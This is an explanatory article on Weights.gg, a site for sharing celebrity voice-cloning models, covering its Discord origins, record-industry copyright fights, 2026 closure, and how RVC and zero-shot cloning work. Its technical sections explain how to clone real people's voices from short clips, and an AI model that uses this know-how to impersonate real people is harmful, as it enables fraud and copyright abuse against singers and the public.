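# Weights.gg: a platform for sharing celebrity voice-cloning models, and its 2026 shutdown

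## What Weights.gg was and the hobby it served

Weights.gg was a website where people made, published and downloaded AI models of particular voices, including those of many singers, politicians and cartoon characters. A visitor could, for instance, use a model to replace the singer's voice in an existing song with somebody else's. A San Francisco start-up ran the site and Replay, a free desktop program that used the site's models. The company announced in March 2026 that it was closing and took the site offline on April 1. In May the New York Times reported that OpenAI had bought the company's intellectual property and hired its staff.

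The company called itself Weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations* compares the site to a social network and says the company had about six employees and roughly $4 million in venture capital. Biometric Update's *OpenAI quietly acquires AI voice cloning startup Weights.gg* also reports a team of six, based in San Francisco. Their agreement is weak evidence because both were summarizing the same New York Times report, which relied on unnamed sources for the sale. Weights' own *We're building the AI inspiration platform* (2024), which invited engineers to apply, also describes a small team working in person in San Francisco.

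According to the same notice, "millions of people" came to the site to create things with AI. The nearest outside figure comes from a competitor, AudioCleaner AI, which put peak traffic at more than 2.2 million visits a month. One frequent user can account for dozens of visits, but that is still a lot of traffic for half a dozen employees to manage.

Neither news account names the founders. PromptLoop's *What Does Weights Do?*, an entry in a company directory, describes the founding team and the company's origins as "not publicly available". But PromptLoop's search was not exhaustive, since it also failed to find the headquarters, which the company had listed in its own job notice. The only corporate name in the sources is Paulson Court Inc., listed as the publisher of the company's phone app in Spark by MWM's *Weights*, a third-party copy of the App Store listing. It may be the start-up's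 legal name, but no company document or news report confirms that.

Weights.gg was online by October 20, 2023. AI Search's undated guide *Where To Find AI Voice Models for Free* includes a picture of the site, and the file names show that it was captured from a video on that date. The voice models on the site already had likes and comments, so it had presumably opened earlier. AI Directory, a catalog of AI products, gives the launch date as "around 2024", which is too late. Replay was available by January 10, 2024, when Rocky (2024) published a walkthrough, *Replay uses AI to cover your favorite songs, separate vocals and instrumentals*. The phone app followed on April 14, 2024, according to Spark by MWM.

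### The vocabulary

Voice cloning means making a computer produce speech or singing that sounds like a particular person. For example, a navigation app could give directions in your grandfather's voice.

In voice conversion, one way of doing this, software changes the voice in an existing recording while keeping the words, timing and melody. For example, someone can read a sentence into a laptop and get it back in Barack Obama's voice, with the same pauses. Because a person has supplied the performance, the software doesn't have to work out how a line should be read or sung.

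A voice model is a file of learned numbers that lets software produce one particular voice. These numbers are the "weights" in the company's name. One hobbyist's list on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can post or download AI models, includes a model of Velma from *Scooby-Doo* as played by Mindy Kaling. Anyone who downloads the file can make their own recording sound like Velma by using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion (RVC), a free program from 2023. Hobbyists used RVC to make most of the models they shared.

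An AI cover is a version of an existing song that uses voice conversion to change who seems to be singing. To make one, a hobbyist separates the vocal from the backing track, converts the vocal, and mixes the two back together. An early Vice account of the hobby mentions a cover of Beyoncé's "Cuff It" in Rihanna's voice.

Developers use the terms "voice cloning" and "voice conversion" loosely. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a review of fake media and its detection, lists a program named Bark-Voice-Cloning under "voice conversion" and gives a couple of other tools both labels. It also lists zero-shot cloning, which copies a voice from a few seconds of audio without training a separate model for it. RVC, by contrast, needs a separate file for each voice, and somebody has to collect recordings and spend time training it. Other people can then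 use the file without repeating that work, so hobbyists had a reason to swap files and to want a good place to do it, such as Weights.gg.

### AI Hub

In the spring of 2023 that place was Discord, a chat service where users set up their own communities, or "servers". Someone using the pseudonym Snoop Dogg opened a server named AI Hub on March 25, 2023. About a month later it had more than 21,000 members, and members had made over 70 models. The founder told Vice that the growth was "pretty surreal" and that most of the early models were the founder's own.

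The timing helped, because in April an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", an original song with the cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew millions of listens before streaming services removed it at the request of Universal Music Group, the label of both singers. On AI Hub, newcomers who wanted to try the same thing could find written guides and people willing to answer questions. Members had also prepared voice models of more than 30 popular singers and code templates for using them in Colab, Google's service for running programs through a web browser. Vice's reporters followed the instructions for two different methods and had their covers within minutes.

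Members kept trying to make it easier. After the Colab templates, a bot on a related server began running the models in response to typed commands. Then a student in the community built Musicfy, an app in which the user imported an audio file, picked an artist and exported the result. The student told Vice that people were using it more than 100,000 times a day almost as soon as it launched. All this happened within weeks of the server's opening, and months before the earliest dated record of Weights.gg.

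About twenty members went beyond single covers and made an album, *UTOP-AI*, with cloned vocals of Travis Scott and other rappers, because they were tired of waiting for Scott's own *Utopia*. YouTube removed it about three hours after release, following a copyright claim from Warner Music Group. One organizer counted roughly 150,000 plays on SoundCloud before the album disappeared there too.

AI Hub's rules prohibited members from distributing copyrighted audio or violating anyone's intellectual property. But a model of a singer has to be trained on recordings of that singer, and for a famous singer those are usually commercial releases. Some members posted the recordings along with the models.

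### The record industry's complaint

In late May 2023, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade group of the US record companies, wrote to Discord about the AI Hub server. According to Stereogum's *RIAA Demands Discord Reveal Members Of Popular AI Vocals Server*, the letter described the server as "dedicated to infringing our members' copyrighted sound recordings". Houghton's *RIAA targets popular AI Hub Discord over copyright infringement* reports that the group wanted Discord to disable the server, delete the files and links and any duplicates, and tell the operators and uploaders that their conduct was illegal.

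On June 14 the RIAA obtained a subpoena against Discord through the federal court in Washington, D.C. US copyright law provides for such subpoenas, which compel an online service to identify users whom a copyright owner accuses of infringement. Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA asks Discord to remove ‘AI Hub’ server hosting copyrighted songs* reports that the subpoena covered names, physical and email addresses, IP addresses, telephone numbers and payment information. Discord had until June 30 to hand over the details or formally object.

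The recordings at issue include "In the Wee Small Hours of the Morning" by Frank Sinatra, "Whenever, Wherever" by Shakira and "Always Be My Baby" by Mariah Carey, according to Stereogum. Quartz reports that the subpoena also named songs by Ludacris, Stevie Wonder and Ariana Grande.

Those are recordings by real singers, not AI covers, which bears on what the RIAA was objecting to. Quartz could not tell from the letters whether the target was the collections of original music or the imitations people made with them. The wording of the May letter suggests the collections, since it refers to files containing the labels' own sound recordings. An AI Hub administrator quoted by Radio X had a similar view, writing that labels had threatened to have models removed mainly because some members had publicly posted whole training sets of copyrighted music. The administrator advised members to stop sharing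 those sets, which would have made complaints less likely without changing how the models were trained.

Discord did not close the server that summer, but according to Complete Music Update (2023), it deleted some of the files and links that the RIAA had pointed to. The publicity did not stop AI Hub from growing. ETCentric's *RIAA Alleges Popular ‘AI Hub’ on Discord Violates Copyright* reports that membership rose from 82,000 in May to 143,000 within weeks. By the autumn it was above half a million.

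Then, in the first days of October 2023, the server disappeared. In the best account, *Popular “AI Hub” Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints*, TorrentFreak thought repeated copyright complaints were the likely reason but could not establish whether the RIAA had played a part. Neither Discord nor TorrentFreak's contact at the original server had replied by the time of publication. The people running a replacement server said someone had edited old posts to insert links to copyrighted material, leaving Discord no choice. They had no connection with the original server, and TorrentFreak could not verify their claim.

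### A library that people could search

The models mostly survived, because many of the files had never been stored on Discord. *Real-time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion* (2023), for example, used test voices found through AI Hub's search function and downloaded from Hugging Face. But in October half a million people lost the catalog and the company of others who knew which models were good.

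AI Search wrote its guide for these people. It begins by saying that AI Hub is gone, then offers four substitutes and searches each for Gura, an animated online streamer. Hugging Face returned plenty of results, but it hosts all kinds of AI models, so the search had to include "rvc" to exclude image generators. Voice Models was tidier, though it was only a table of links to files stored elsewhere. A public spreadsheet listed download counts and spare links, but using it took some fiddling with filters.

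The remaining option, Weights.gg, showed a picture with each voice, which helps when two singers share a name. It also displayed likes and comments, so visitors could guess which of several models was best. AI Search's one complaint was that downloading required an account. The guide claimed that the four places together had most or all of what AI Hub used to offer, but gave no count to support this.

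Other companies sought the same audience. Voicify, which advertised AI covers made in seconds, had models of Taylor Swift, Eminem, Donald Trump and SpongeBob. Like Weights.gg, it faced opposition from the RIAA, as TorrentFreak's *RIAA Reports AI Vocal Cloning Site ‘Voicify’ to the U.S. Government* describes.

The evidence doesn't establish that Weights.gg grew out of AI Hub, although the first dated sign of the site comes about two weeks after the server's removal. On a Hugging Face page, one modeler tells fans to look for their work on AI Hub, Weights.gg and a third community, AI Hispano. This shows that Weights.gg and AI Hub shared at least one contributor, though "AI Hub" could mean one of the servers that later took over the name. It doesn't show who started the company, or whether they were already building the site while AI Hub was still open.

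### Not Weights & Biases

Weights.gg was unrelated to Weights & Biases, a much better-known company whose software helps developers track their experiments while building AI models. Both names come from machine-learning jargon, in which "weights" and "biases" are the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. Weights & Biases has its own website, wandb.ai, and its *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives its legal name as Weights and Biases, LLC.

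The two companies are easy to confuse because both were acquired. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed to buy Weights & Biases in March 2025 and completed the purchase that May, for about $1.7 billion according to AI Directory. OpenAI bought Weights.gg about a year later, for a price neither side has disclosed.

Even MuseHub's *Replay* (2024), the program's sales page in an online store for music software, wrongly places the voice library on "Weights & Biases", though it correctly names Weights as the maker. The mistake was still there a year and several versions later, in MuseHub's *Replay* (2025).

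### Timeline

- **March 25, 2023:** A hobbyist using the name Snoop Dogg opens the AI Hub server on Discord.
- **June 14, 2023:** The RIAA obtains a subpoena requiring Discord to identify AI Hub users.
- **Early October 2023:** AI Hub disappears from Discord, with more than 500,000 members.
- **October 20, 2023:** Date of the earliest known screenshot of weights.gg.
- **April 1, 2026:** Weights.gg goes offline, after a closure notice in March.
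- **May 15, 2026:** The New York Times reports the sale to OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Adds Voice AI Startup Weights.gg to Its Stable*.

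## How a recording becomes a voice model

Retrieval-based Voice Conversion (RVC) is the program behind most of the hobby's voice models. Its developers created the code repository on March 27, 2023, two days after the AI Hub Discord server opened, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In the project's slogan, they promised a good model from ten minutes of voice data or less. The license let anyone copy, change or sell the code, so other developers could build it into their own apps.

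RVC changes only the timbre of a performance, the quality that lets you tell two people apart when they sing the same word on the same note. This requires a description of the performance that leaves out the performer's timbre, and a neural network that can turn that description into sound in one particular voice.

Suppose Ana has trained a model of her voice and wants to hear herself on a song her brother Tom recorded with his band.

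### Converting a song

Ana has only the finished song, so she first uses a separation program to split it into Tom's vocal and a backing track. RVC includes models from one such program, Ultimate Vocal Remover. The vocal track often still has some echo or a trace of drums.

RVC then turns the vocal into features, which are lists of numbers that capture what Tom is singing and as little as possible about who is singing it. A network called HuBERT does this. Its developers trained it by hiding short stretches of speech and having it predict what was missing. A deep voice and a high voice both produce a "t" and an "ee" when they say "tea", so a network can't do this well without representing speech sounds.

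HuBERT's features still contain enough information about the speaker to identify people fairly well. A variant named ContentVec keeps less of this information. Its developers randomly converted training clips into other people's voices and trained the network to produce the same features regardless of the voice. RVC's documentation mentions only HuBERT, but the version it uses seems to be ContentVec or something close to it. It outputs a list of numbers every 20 milliseconds, and in the first version of RVC each list has 256 numbers.

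RVC measures the melody separately, as a frequency for every hundredth of a second. The frequency of a sung note, in hertz (Hz), is the number of times per second that the singer's vocal folds open and close. Users can choose among several pitch trackers. The default, RMVPE, can follow a voice even when imperfect separation has left instruments audible.

Tom's voice is lower than Ana's, so she may want to move the melody up. RVC multiplies every frequency by the same amount:

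new frequency = f × 2^(n/12)

Here f is the original frequency and n is the number of semitones, the steps between neighboring keys on a piano. If Tom sings a note at 110 Hz and Ana raises it by 12 semitones, the result is 110 × 2^(12/12) = 110 × 2 = 220 Hz. RVC-Project's *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion*, the developers' description of a later version, gives 12 as the setting for an octave up and −12 for an octave down. Notes shifted by a full octave keep their names, so the vocal still fits the backing. A shift of 7 semitones would give 110 × 2^(7/12), or about 165 Hz, and Ana would have to shift the backing as well because the vocal would be in a different key.

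### The retrieval step

The features from Tom's performance contain some traces of his voice, so the converted voice drifts toward his. RVC's developers call this "tone leakage" and counter it by replacing part of each list of numbers with ones from Ana's recordings.

While training the model, RVC saved the features of all Ana's training audio. When Tom sings the vowel in "moon", the program searches that collection for the eight lists most similar to his. Because the features mostly describe speech sounds, these will usually come from moments when Ana made a similar vowel. RVC averages the eight, giving the closer matches more weight, and blends the average with Tom's original:

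new feature = r × retrieved + (1 − r) × original

The setting r, which the software calls the index rate, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one number in Tom's list is 0.4, and the corresponding number in the average from Ana's recordings is 0.8. At the default r of 0.75, the new number is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. RVC does the same to every number in the list. The result would be Tom's 0.4 if r were 0, and Ana's 0.8 if r were 1.

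Ten minutes of Ana's audio produces about 30,000 lists, and a three-minute vocal produces 9,000. Comparing every list from one with every list from the other would take 270 million comparisons. RVC avoids most of them with Faiss, a search library from Facebook's researchers. RVC's *faiss tuning TIPS* explains that Faiss sorts the stored lists into groups of similar ones ahead of time, then searches only the groups nearest to the list it has to match. It occasionally misses the best match, but according to the guide, RVC doesn't need much accuracy here and searching a single group is fine.

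A higher r isn't always better. If Ana recorded herself on a cheap microphone and Tom's band used a studio, borrowing more from her recordings makes the result sound more like her but also more like the microphone. RVC-Project warns that setting r too high produces audible glitches (artifacts). It also describes r as a control on accent, which makes sense because the retrieved sounds include Ana's pronunciation.

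Breaths and consonants such as "s" and "f" have no pitch, and a poor match can turn them into a harsh tearing noise, so RVC mostly keeps Tom's original features for these sounds. At the default settings, only about a quarter of the final value comes from Ana's recordings (0.33 × 0.75 ≈ 0.25).

### From features back to sound

At this point RVC has a description of what to sing and on which notes, but no audio. A network based on VITS, a design originally developed to turn text into speech, produces the audio.

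The last part of this network works a little like a human voice. Vocal folds make a buzz at a certain pitch, and the throat and mouth shape the buzz into an "ah" or an "oo". RVC generates an artificial buzz at the frequency it measured, adds some noise, and passes both through layers that shape them into Ana's version of the sound. Because the buzz closely follows Tom's measured pitch, the converted recording keeps his vibrato and slides between notes.

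By default, RVC also adjusts the loudness of the new vocal to roughly follow Tom's. It processes a long recording in sections and looks for quiet places to cut, so that a join is less likely to fall in the middle of a note.

Ana then mixes the new vocal with the backing track from the first step. RVC preserves the timing, so the two should already line up.

### Training

Ana first has to make her model from recordings of herself. RVC cuts the recordings at long silences and then into pieces of about four seconds. It extracts the features and pitch from each piece with the same tools it will later use on Tom's voice.

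During training, the network tries to rebuild each piece of audio from its features and pitch. These contain little about Ana's timbre, so the network has to supply it. At first the result resembles some other voice, and after each attempt the software adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Eventually the network can turn the features and pitch of any "oo" at 220 Hz into Ana's "oo" at 220 Hz, even if they came from Tom and the network has never received recordings of Tom and Ana singing the same thing.

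During training, one part of the VITS network compresses the real recording into a compact code, and a decoder turns the code back into sound. Another part predicts that code from only the features and the pitch. Training improves the reconstruction and brings the predicted code closer to the real one. A separate network also scores how real the rebuilt audio sounds, which discourages the dull, blurred output that comes from minimizing average error alone. When Ana converts Tom's song, there is no recording of her singing it to compress, so RVC uses the predicted code.

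An epoch is one pass through all the training audio. Ten minutes of audio makes about 150 four-second pieces, ignoring a small overlap between them. If the computer updates the weights after each batch of ten pieces, an epoch takes 15 updates and 200 epochs take 3,000.

The right number of epochs depends on the recordings. The FAQ in RVC's documentation advises 20 to 30 for poor, noisy audio, since further training won't improve it, and considers 200 acceptable for a long, clean set. AI Hub's *Epochs & TensorBoard* advises against picking a number in advance. It recommends watching training graphs and stopping before the model overtrains, which means fitting the training clips so closely that it gets worse at anything else. The two approaches are compatible if the FAQ's numbers are only a starting point.

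### Why ten minutes can be enough

Ten minutes of audio is enough for Ana's model because RVC starts from pretrained weights, so the model doesn't have to learn how human speech works from scratch. The developers had already trained the network on nearly 50 hours of VCTK, a public collection of many English speakers reading aloud, which is about 300 times as much audio as Ana's. HuBERT and the pitch tracker also come ready-made. Training on her recordings only has to adjust a network that can already produce voices so that it produces one particular voice.

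RVC's FAQ is more cautious than the developers' slogan. It suggests 10 to 50 minutes of recordings, or 5 to 10 if they are very clean and the voice is distinctive. Some people reported success with one or two minutes, which the FAQ says might work for a voice like a high, airy anime girl's, but others couldn't reproduce it. The developers knew of no success with less than a minute. These figures come from their experience, not a controlled test. They explain why cartoon characters suited the hobby, since cartoon voices are usually distinctive and the actors recorded them in a studio.

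How clean the audio is matters more than how much there is. AI Hub's *Datasets*, a guide for people recording themselves, recommends closing the windows, unplugging the fridge and choosing a room full of beds, couches and pillows to absorb echo. A hobbyist modeling a famous singer can't control how the singer was recorded, and has to use interviews or finished songs, which need separating and cleaning first.

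### The model file and the index file

Training creates two files that another person might want. The model file contains the adjusted weights of the VITS network, which can produce Ana's voice. It is a little over 60 MB, about the size of an album of MP3s. The index file contains the features from her recordings, arranged for fast searching, and RVC uses it for the retrieval step.

Neither file contains playable audio. The files also leave out HuBERT and the pitch tracker, which everyone who installs RVC already has, so a person sharing a voice only has to send the data specific to that voice.

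The index is optional. According to RVC's FAQ, a model trained long enough on plenty of good audio leaks so little of the performer's tone that its maker needn't create or share an index. Without one, RVC skips the blend and uses the performer's features unchanged. Someone who downloads a voice without its index may therefore get a worse result than its maker did, and the difference will be greatest for models made from short or noisy recordings.

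RVC also saves much larger files, of several hundred megabytes, so that a user can pause training and resume it later. New users sometimes shared these files by mistake, and the software might not run them. RVC can also merge two model files to produce a voice between the originals.

Training requires a decent graphics card, and according to RVC's FAQ, one with under 4 GB of memory isn't worth trying. Weights.gg offered one-click training for people who didn't want to handle the process themselves. For popular singers, someone else had usually trained a model already.

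### What goes wrong, and how it sounds

**Noise in the training audio.** The network learns to reproduce the recordings, including any flaws. If a fan hums behind every sentence, the hum becomes part of the voice and appears in every song the model produces. More training reproduces the hum more accurately. Noise in the performance being converted causes a different problem. HuBERT reacts to noise as well as to speech, according to the notes for so-vits-svc-fork, a related program. RVC can then turn a cough or a chair scraping into a burst of mumbling in the cloned voice.

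Producers add reverb, or faint echoes, to nearly every commercial vocal, and the software that separates vocals from music tends to leave it in. *RVC Model Cloud Training*, a hobbyist's instructions for a training tool, warns that a model trained on such vocals sounds muddy and recommends a second program to remove the echo. A producer can easily add reverb to a voice recorded without it, but a model trained on echoing vocals will put some of that echo on every word, even in a song meant to sound close and quiet, and the echo is hard to remove afterward.

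**Notes outside the trained range.** If Ana trained her model on ordinary speech, most of the examples will be near her speaking pitch. If a song's chorus is at three times that frequency, the network has no examples to draw on. It still produces a sound, but the voice may turn thin or hoarse, or stop resembling hers. Moving the song down an octave often helps, and so does adding some high singing to the training set. The software also sorts pitches into 255 steps covering 50 to 1,100 Hz, so any note above 1,100 Hz, just above a soprano's high C, is assigned to the top step.

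Pitch trackers sometimes report a note an octave too high or too low, especially when the voice is rough or instruments are still audible. RVC reproduces whatever note it receives, so the voice sounds like it is yodeling. Smoothing the pitch readings removes many of these jumps, though RVC-Project says it can also make the voice less breathy.

Even when everything else works, the cover can still have Tom's phrasing rather than Ana's, because RVC is designed to preserve his timing, vibrato and slides. If Ana usually hits a note cleanly and Tom slides up to it, her friends will hear her voice with his habits. A good impressionist will therefore get a more convincing cover than a poor one from the same model file.

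Research systems that do try to change phrasing still don't match real singers' style. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which seven teams tried to convert a singer from one style to another, for instance from plain singing to singing with vibrato. Listeners rated the results alongside real recordings. Five systems matched the real recordings in sounding like the right singer, but none matched them in singing style, where the top systems scored around 70% and the real recordings about 90%. Naturalness scores were closer, at about 3.7 against 3.9 on a five-point scale. Breathy singing, vibrato and slides caused most of the difficulty.

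The success on identity is less impressive than it sounds, because the singer was the same before and after the conversion. In the previous contest, in 2023, teams had to turn one singer into another, as an AI cover does. The top system matched real singing on naturalness but reached only 65% on similarity to the target, against 80% for real recordings. AI covers took off that year, and their most enthusiastic fans thought they were hearing a closer match than even the best researchers could produce.

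### Cloning without training

Zero-shot cloning doesn't need Ana's training session. Developers train one large network on many voices, and when they use it, they give it a short clip of a voice that wasn't in the training data. The network imitates the voice in the clip without any change to its weights.

F5-TTS, an open-source system, takes a voice clip and some text, then starts from random noise and refines it in steps into speech that fits both. Because the input is text, nobody has to perform the line, but the system has to set the pauses and emphasis itself, and the user can't easily make it sing a given melody.

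Instant voice cloning needs much less audio than RVC. ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, has seen excellent results from 30 seconds, according to its *How many voice samples should I upload for Instant Voice Cloning?* The company expects audio beyond two or three minutes to bring little improvement and sometimes make the results less stable, whereas more clean audio usually helps when training a model.

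Zero-shot conversion is the closer rival to RVC for covers because it keeps a human performance. *Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers* (2024) introduced Seed-VC, which can convert speech or singing using a clip of 1 to 30 seconds. To address the same leakage problem that RVC faced, Seed-VC's training altered the timbre of each source recording, so the network couldn't succeed by copying the source voice and had to take the timbre from the clip.

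Seed-VC's developers also compared it directly with RVC on singing. They trained a separate RVC model for each of four target voices, and gave Seed-VC one random utterance from each. Seed-VC scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of similarity to the target voice, at 0.7405 against 0.7264. The gap was larger in how accurately speech-recognition software could transcribe the converted singing, with 28.5% of characters wrong for RVC and 19.7% for Seed-VC. RVC did slightly better on automatic ratings of audio quality and on following the melody.

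That result is remarkable for a system given only one utterance. But the developers were testing their own product on only four target voices, and the outcome depends on how carefully they trained the RVC models they hoped to beat.

*R2-SVC* (2025), which presents a rival zero-shot singing system, reported less flattering results for Seed-VC. Seed-VC's character errors rose from 12% on ordinary material to 26% on a harder set. Listeners' ratings of how closely the result resembled the target fell from an already low 1.90 to 1.21, on a type of scale that normally runs from 1 to 5. These researchers also had a system to promote. But while the listeners' ratings fell, the automatic similarity score rose slightly, from 71% to 72%. Automatic measures of similarity can apparently miss differences that are obvious to people, which is a reason to be careful with the Seed-VC developers' comparison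 and with any benchmark that relies on such a measure.

### What the benchmarks tested

*ClonEval* (Christop, Kuczyński and Kubis, 2025) gave five zero-shot text-to-speech systems a clip of a voice and a different sentence to say. It then used a network named WavLM to reduce the clip and the generated speech to lists of numbers, and measured how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

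On audiobook recordings, all five systems scored between 0.88 and 0.91. Scores were lower on four collections of acted emotional speech, where OuteTTS had the lowest, 0.54. Averages over all the collections ranged from 0.75 for OuteTTS to 0.84 for XTTS-v2. Every system did best on neutral speech, and three did worst on fear, although the gaps were often small. XTTS-v2, for example, averaged 0.85 on neutral speech and 0.79 on fear.

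ClonEval regards scores above 0.7 as effective cloning, but that threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how recordings of two different people would score. ClonEval acknowledges that it is unclear how well WavLM agrees with human judgment, and that some systems may have been trained on the test recordings. One of the collections of emotional speech has only two speakers, and another has only two sentences. The benchmark is therefore more useful for ranking systems than for deciding whether a clone would fool a listener.

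*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is larger. It tested how zero-shot cloning performs outside controlled laboratory conditions, using 204 speakers, 14,370 test items and 18 open-source systems, including F5-TTS but not Voxtral. The "RVC" in its name stands for "Robustness in Voice Clone" and is unrelated to Retrieval-based Voice Conversion.

- **Length of the clip:** Quality improved quickly until the clip reached about 8 to 12 seconds, and then more slowly. Some of the stronger systems continued to benefit from longer clips.
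- **Long texts:** Every system made more word errors when it had to read a long passage.
- **Background noise:** About half the systems kept the words nearly as accurate when the clip had noise in it, and the others got worse. A second person talking in the clip made all of them worse.
- **Compression:** Converting the output to formats such as low-quality MP3 reduced its clarity for every system. Simulated telephone audio did the most noticeable damage.
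- **Emotion:** The systems expressed emotion less reliably when reading scam scripts than when reading ordinary sentences, even though the scripts were full of urgency and fear. The judge here was another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether nine detectors could tell the clones from real recordings. They reported the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate when it is set to misjudge the same proportion of real and fake speech. Guessing would give 50%. The typical detector's rate was under 1% on clones from OZSpeech, about 12% on F5-TTS and 41% on Qwen3-TTS. It was only 5% on XTTS-v2, the overall winner in ClonEval, so a clone can closely resemble the right person and still be easy for software to detect.

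They also tested tools that let a speaker add faint interference to a recording before publishing it. People barely notice the interference, but it disrupts cloning. The best of these tools worked against most of the systems, and running the protected audio through a noise remover didn't fully restore the clones. This helps someone about to publish a podcast, but it does little for a singer with decades of unprotected albums already in circulation.

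Both benchmarks tested systems that read text aloud, and neither included singing or a comparison with RVC, so they are of limited use for judging AI covers. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that zero-shot voice conversion systems still have trouble reproducing the nonverbal parts of highly expressive speech. In *HQ-SVC*, Bai, Geng and Wang (2026) describe a newer system for singing that beat earlier zero-shot methods in their tests.

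### What this does to a library of trained voices

Hobbyists shared model files so that others wouldn't have to train their own. Zero-shot cloning needs only a good clip of about ten seconds, and almost anyone who has given an interview has supplied enough audio. Trained files have therefore lost most of their value for speech. The clip is also a smaller file, since ten seconds of uncompressed audio takes up less than 1 MB and an RVC model takes up more than 60 MB.

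Singing was the center of the hobby, and it is harder to clone from one clip, which shows how a person sounds on only a few notes in one mood. A good training set can range from whispers to belted choruses, and RVC can draw on all of it. That should give a carefully made model an advantage on a demanding song, but the Seed-VC comparison found little sign of one, and there is no large independent test. Training also needs less data and time than it used to. Seed-VC has an optional form that needs as little as one utterance and two minutes on a modest graphics processor, so people have less reason to borrow somebody else's model even where a trained one is still better.

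A catalog is still useful with zero-shot cloning, because someone has to find a clean clip of the right character from the right season of a show, and most people would rather search for a clip than make one. But a competitor can assemble a catalog of short clips much faster than hobbyists can train thousands of models, so a large collection of model files protects a company much less than it did in 2023.

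## How the site and the Replay program worked

Weights.gg worked entirely in a web browser, while Replay did its work on the user's own computer.

Without either one, a beginner had a lot to set up. Rentry's *The Definitive AI Cover Guide (For Local)*, written by a hobbyist, starts with a list of requirements: a version of RVC called Mangio, a program for watching the training graphs, another for separating songs, the audio editor Adobe Audition, and "a really kickass GPU" (graphics card). It also says not to put RVC in a folder with a space in its path.

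Even using somebody else's finished model took some effort. GitHub's *RVC GUI* describes a simplified program that converts recordings but doesn't train models. Windows users have a shortcut, but the instructions otherwise begin with installing the programming language Python and typing commands that vary by type of computer.

People without a good graphics card could use one over the internet, an option included in AI Hub's *How to Make Voice Models* (2024). But they still had to clean up their audio, get RVC running and learn to read the training graphs.

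### Making a voice on the site

In September 2024 a hobbyist called TheUnknownKoala4545 used Weights.gg to make a model of Link, the hero of the *Zelda* games, as he sounds on the Philips CD-i, a 1990s console.

Users first gave the site some audio. AudioCleaner AI and Moge's product directory entry, *Weights.gg*, both report that users could upload recordings or use YouTube videos. With YouTube, they didn't have to download a clip and extract the sound.

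The site then trained the model on computers the company provided. This removed the two biggest obstacles, because the user needed no graphics card and no software except a browser.

The site seems to have chosen the technical settings too. TheUnknownKoala4545 kept one list of 22 models made elsewhere and another of nine made on Weights.gg. The first list gives the number of epochs, or passes through the training audio, for every model, ranging from 145 to 1,000. The second list doesn't include epochs, probably because the hobbyist no longer had to choose the number.

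There are no published figures for how long training took on the site. Replicate, a company that rents out AI software by the run, offers similar RVC training on a data-center graphics card. A typical run takes about two minutes and costs about 12 cents, though both vary with the audio. A company can easily afford to give away one run, but giving them to hundreds of thousands of people every week is much harder to afford.

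### Publishing it

Each published model had its own page with a permanent address, which its maker could send to friends. Before that, hobbyists uploaded their models to general file hosts such as Hugging Face and posted the links wherever other fans might see them.

*Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, a collection of voice models that somebody saved on Hugging Face, includes two of the site's records, with the kind of details a model page needed. One is for a model of the actor Liam Neeson's voice. Its title gives his name, the version of RVC and the number of epochs, and its tags are "RVC v2" and "English". The record also has space for audio samples, but the model's maker supplied none.

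The maker's description of the Liam Neeson model is more useful than the tags. The maker wrote that the training audio was about ten minutes of interviews and movie scenes, and that the model "doesn't seem to be very good at singing", although the choice of songs might have been the reason. Users could read this before downloading the model.

### Where the first models came from

The other surviving record is for a voice model of a soft-spoken Arnold Schwarzenegger. It lists an upload date of September 4, 2023, and the Neeson record lists July 25, but the addresses of the two pages suggest that Weights.gg created both pages on the same day.

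Each address ends in a 25-character code, apparently in a common format called CUID, which begins with the time of creation. The decoded times mostly match the dates in TheUnknownKoala4545's list. Seven of the eight are within about a day of the date the hobbyist wrote down, and the other is more than six weeks earlier. The codes for the Schwarzenegger and Neeson pages give creation times six minutes apart on September 6, 2023.

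CUIDs also contain a counter, which rose by about 28,000 between those two pages. The counter may include files and user accounts as well as models, so the increase doesn't measure the size of the library. But the counter rose far too fast for people uploading models by hand.

The company was probably copying in models that hobbyists had already posted elsewhere. Both records contain a Hugging Face download link and the maker's Discord user number, which suggests that the company collected the models from a Discord server, quite possibly AI Hub. Some makers may not have known that their work was on the new site.

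If this is right, Weights was filling its library about a month before AI Hub disappeared and six weeks before the earliest known screenshot of the site. The site may not have been open to the public yet.

### Finding and using a voice

A visitor who found the Link model in the search results could use it without downloading it or running any other program. The visitor gave the site a song and got back a finished cover.

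The site could also read typed text aloud in a chosen voice. RVC can't do this alone, because it needs a human or computer-generated voice to convert. According to Spark by MWM, users of the phone app could type text, record themselves or import audio from YouTube, and then select a "base" voice such as Anna, James or Vlad. The base voice probably read the text, and the voice model then converted the reading. If so, the result would have had the base voice's pauses and emphasis rather than the character's.

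The phone app offered the same features as the website to people without a suitable computer. Its store description advertised voice covers and voice models "in just a few clicks". The app had in-app purchases, according to *Weights: AI Voice Covers*, an entry on the app-tracking site AppGoblin.

### Replay

Replay, which ran on Windows and macOS, let people make covers on their own computers. The company could offer it for free more easily than the website because the user's computer did the expensive processing.

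Users could install Replay without typing commands, but unlike the website, it still relied on their computer's hardware. Rocky, who tried it in January 2024, had to download roughly 5 to 6 GB of additional files before using it and recommended leaving more than 10 GB of disk space free. The program needed at least 8 GB of memory and sometimes crashed on computers with less than 16 GB. It worked without a graphics card but ran more slowly. With an Nvidia RTX 3080, a fairly powerful card, Rocky converted a song by the Taiwanese band Mayday in under a minute.

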